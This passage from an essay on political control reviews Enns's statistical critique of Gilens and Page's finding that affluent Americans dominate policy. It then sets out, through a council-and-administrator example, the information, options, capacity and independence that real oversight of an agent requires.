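Average and affluent citizens mostly want the same policies. In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, Enns (2026) reports a correlation of 0.94 between the two groups' levels of support.

This implies that average citizens often get the policies they want, which some people find reassuring, but it does not show that they control policy. The little brother in Napel and Widgrén's example was happy with most of what the older boys did, even though he had no vote. Gilens and Page make the same point and call this situation "democracy by coincidence".

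The agreement is a more serious problem for their statistics, because when two groups nearly always want the same thing, it is hard to tell which one the government is following. Across studies of this kind, the estimated differences in influence between income groups are much larger when a model includes several groups at once than when each group is modeled separately.

Enns also doubts that people at the 90th income percentile could dominate American politics. In 2022, a family with two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could have an income at that level. Gilens and Page suspect that much of the influence they found belongs to multimillionaires and billionaires, but ordinary surveys reach too few of them to show it.

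In earlier work, Gilens had tried to separate the effects of different income groups' support by looking only at policies on which that support differed by more than ten percentage points. Among the 723 policies where the affluent and the poor (people at the 10th percentile) differed this much, the estimated effect of support was 0.46 for the affluent and 0.02 for the poor. Enns argues that the estimate for the poor is an example of *Simpson's paradox*, in which a trend that holds in each part of the data disappears when we combine the parts.

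Enns divides the policies into those the affluent favour more and those the poor favour more. Within each set, policies with more support among the poor are more likely to be adopted. But the policies the affluent favour more pass more often and tend to have less support among the poor, which hides the trend when the two sets are combined. After Enns adjusts for this difference between the sets, the estimates are 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent.

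He also created 1,000 artificial datasets in which the government gave equal weight to support from the rich and from the poor. On these datasets, Gilens's method typically gave an effect of 0.49 for the rich and −0.01 for the poor, almost exactly what it had given on the real data.

In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”* (Gelman 2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman asked Enns whether this changes the political conclusion much, since policies still pass more often when the affluent favour them more than the poor do. Enns replied that this pattern is not responsiveness as political scientists define it. He thinks it implausible that politicians compare the two groups' levels of support, so something else must explain the pattern.

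Gelman's question seems the right one to ask about control. The preference test depends only on whether policy would change if one group changed its mind and the other didn't, not on whether politicians compare the groups. Enns's artificial governments include the pattern that Gelman asked about. Suppose 60% of the affluent favour a policy, and support among the poor rises from 45% to 75%. The poor now favour it more than the affluent do, so the policy loses its advantage, and the artificial government becomes less likely to adopt it. This government gives the two groups equal weight in one part of the calculation, but not equal control.

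Enns gives good reasons to reject the claim that ordinary Americans have no influence, but he doesn't show that they have as much as the affluent. He accepts that we can't tell from Gilens's data how influence differs between income groups. He finds that policy reflects the preferences of the public as a whole, even after he accounts for business and other interest groups.

Even a strong link between opinion and policy would not show that the public is in control. In the referendum model, the budget rises by 2 million for every extra million the voter wants, although the setter always proposes the largest budget she will accept. A reader commenting on Gelman's post suspects that American politics works somewhat like this, with policies reaching the agenda only if some part of the richest 1% supports them, and the rest of the public having a say only over those policies. Gilens and Page included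 many proposals that Congress never seriously discussed, but their data don't show which proposals politicians rejected and which they refused to consider.

### What real control requires

Suppose no demolition can go ahead without the council's approval, and the council wants to save the old reading room. Its success depends on more than its right to refuse.

First, the council has to know that Nora's plan would destroy the room. It needn't study every plan itself, but it needs a source that would report something different if the facts were different. Neighbours who complain can alert it. In referendums, voters often know the status quo better than the proposal and are unsure what the proposal's sponsor wants. Lupia (1992) studies when such votes serve the majority and when they serve organised minorities that control the agenda. His model includes endorsements that voters can trust, which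 may give them enough information to vote sensibly on a proposal they haven't read.

The council also needs a say in the options. If Nora offers it only a choice between demolishing the room and leaving a leaking roof over the children's section, it may vote for demolition even though a repair would be cheap. It could protect itself by amending her proposal or asking someone else for a different one. A better fallback if it rejected her proposal, such as an automatic budget for urgent repairs, would also help, as long as she couldn't wear the council down with a series of proposals.

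A council with the formal right to decide also needs enough time and money to act, and staff who will carry out its decision. Its members must expect each other to do their part. Aghion and Tirole show how this can fail when a company has several owners. If five partners share the profits equally, each gets only a fifth of what she adds by supervising the manager, so all of them may leave the supervision to the others.

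Voters can have the same problem. Enns cites Yosef Bhatti and Robert Erikson's argument that politicians could ignore the middle and lower income groups, who are a majority, only if those people didn't notice or didn't care enough to vote them out. Kim and Leo's silence suggests a third possibility, that voters notice and care but each expects the others to do nothing.

Finally, the council's information, options and ability to act must not all depend on the person it is trying to control. Suppose each of the three is in place 90% of the time. If they fail independently, the council can get its way in about 73% of cases. But suppose Nora writes the reports, draws up the options and manages the staff, and interferes with one of these whenever she cares about the result. The council might still get its way 73% of the time, but only on matters she doesn't care about, so it would have no control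 over her.

Complete independence is too much to ask, since anyone who delegates work relies on other people. The council can let Nora write the reports if an inspector checks some of them and she would lose her job for lying. Even an honest adviser can weaken a person's independence. Boudreaux writes down his own ideas before he asks an AI model anything, because he worries he will tend to accept whatever it gives him.

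None of these conditions involves a formal right. Petra and the mafia godfather both had real authority without one. A right usually helps because courts and officials will enforce its holder's decisions, but it doesn't give her better options or help her choose among them. Aghion and Tirole report that legal scholars were coming to similar conclusions about liability. On this view, a director who oversees only a few activities should bear more of the blame for harm done by a company, because she has a real chance to know what is going on.
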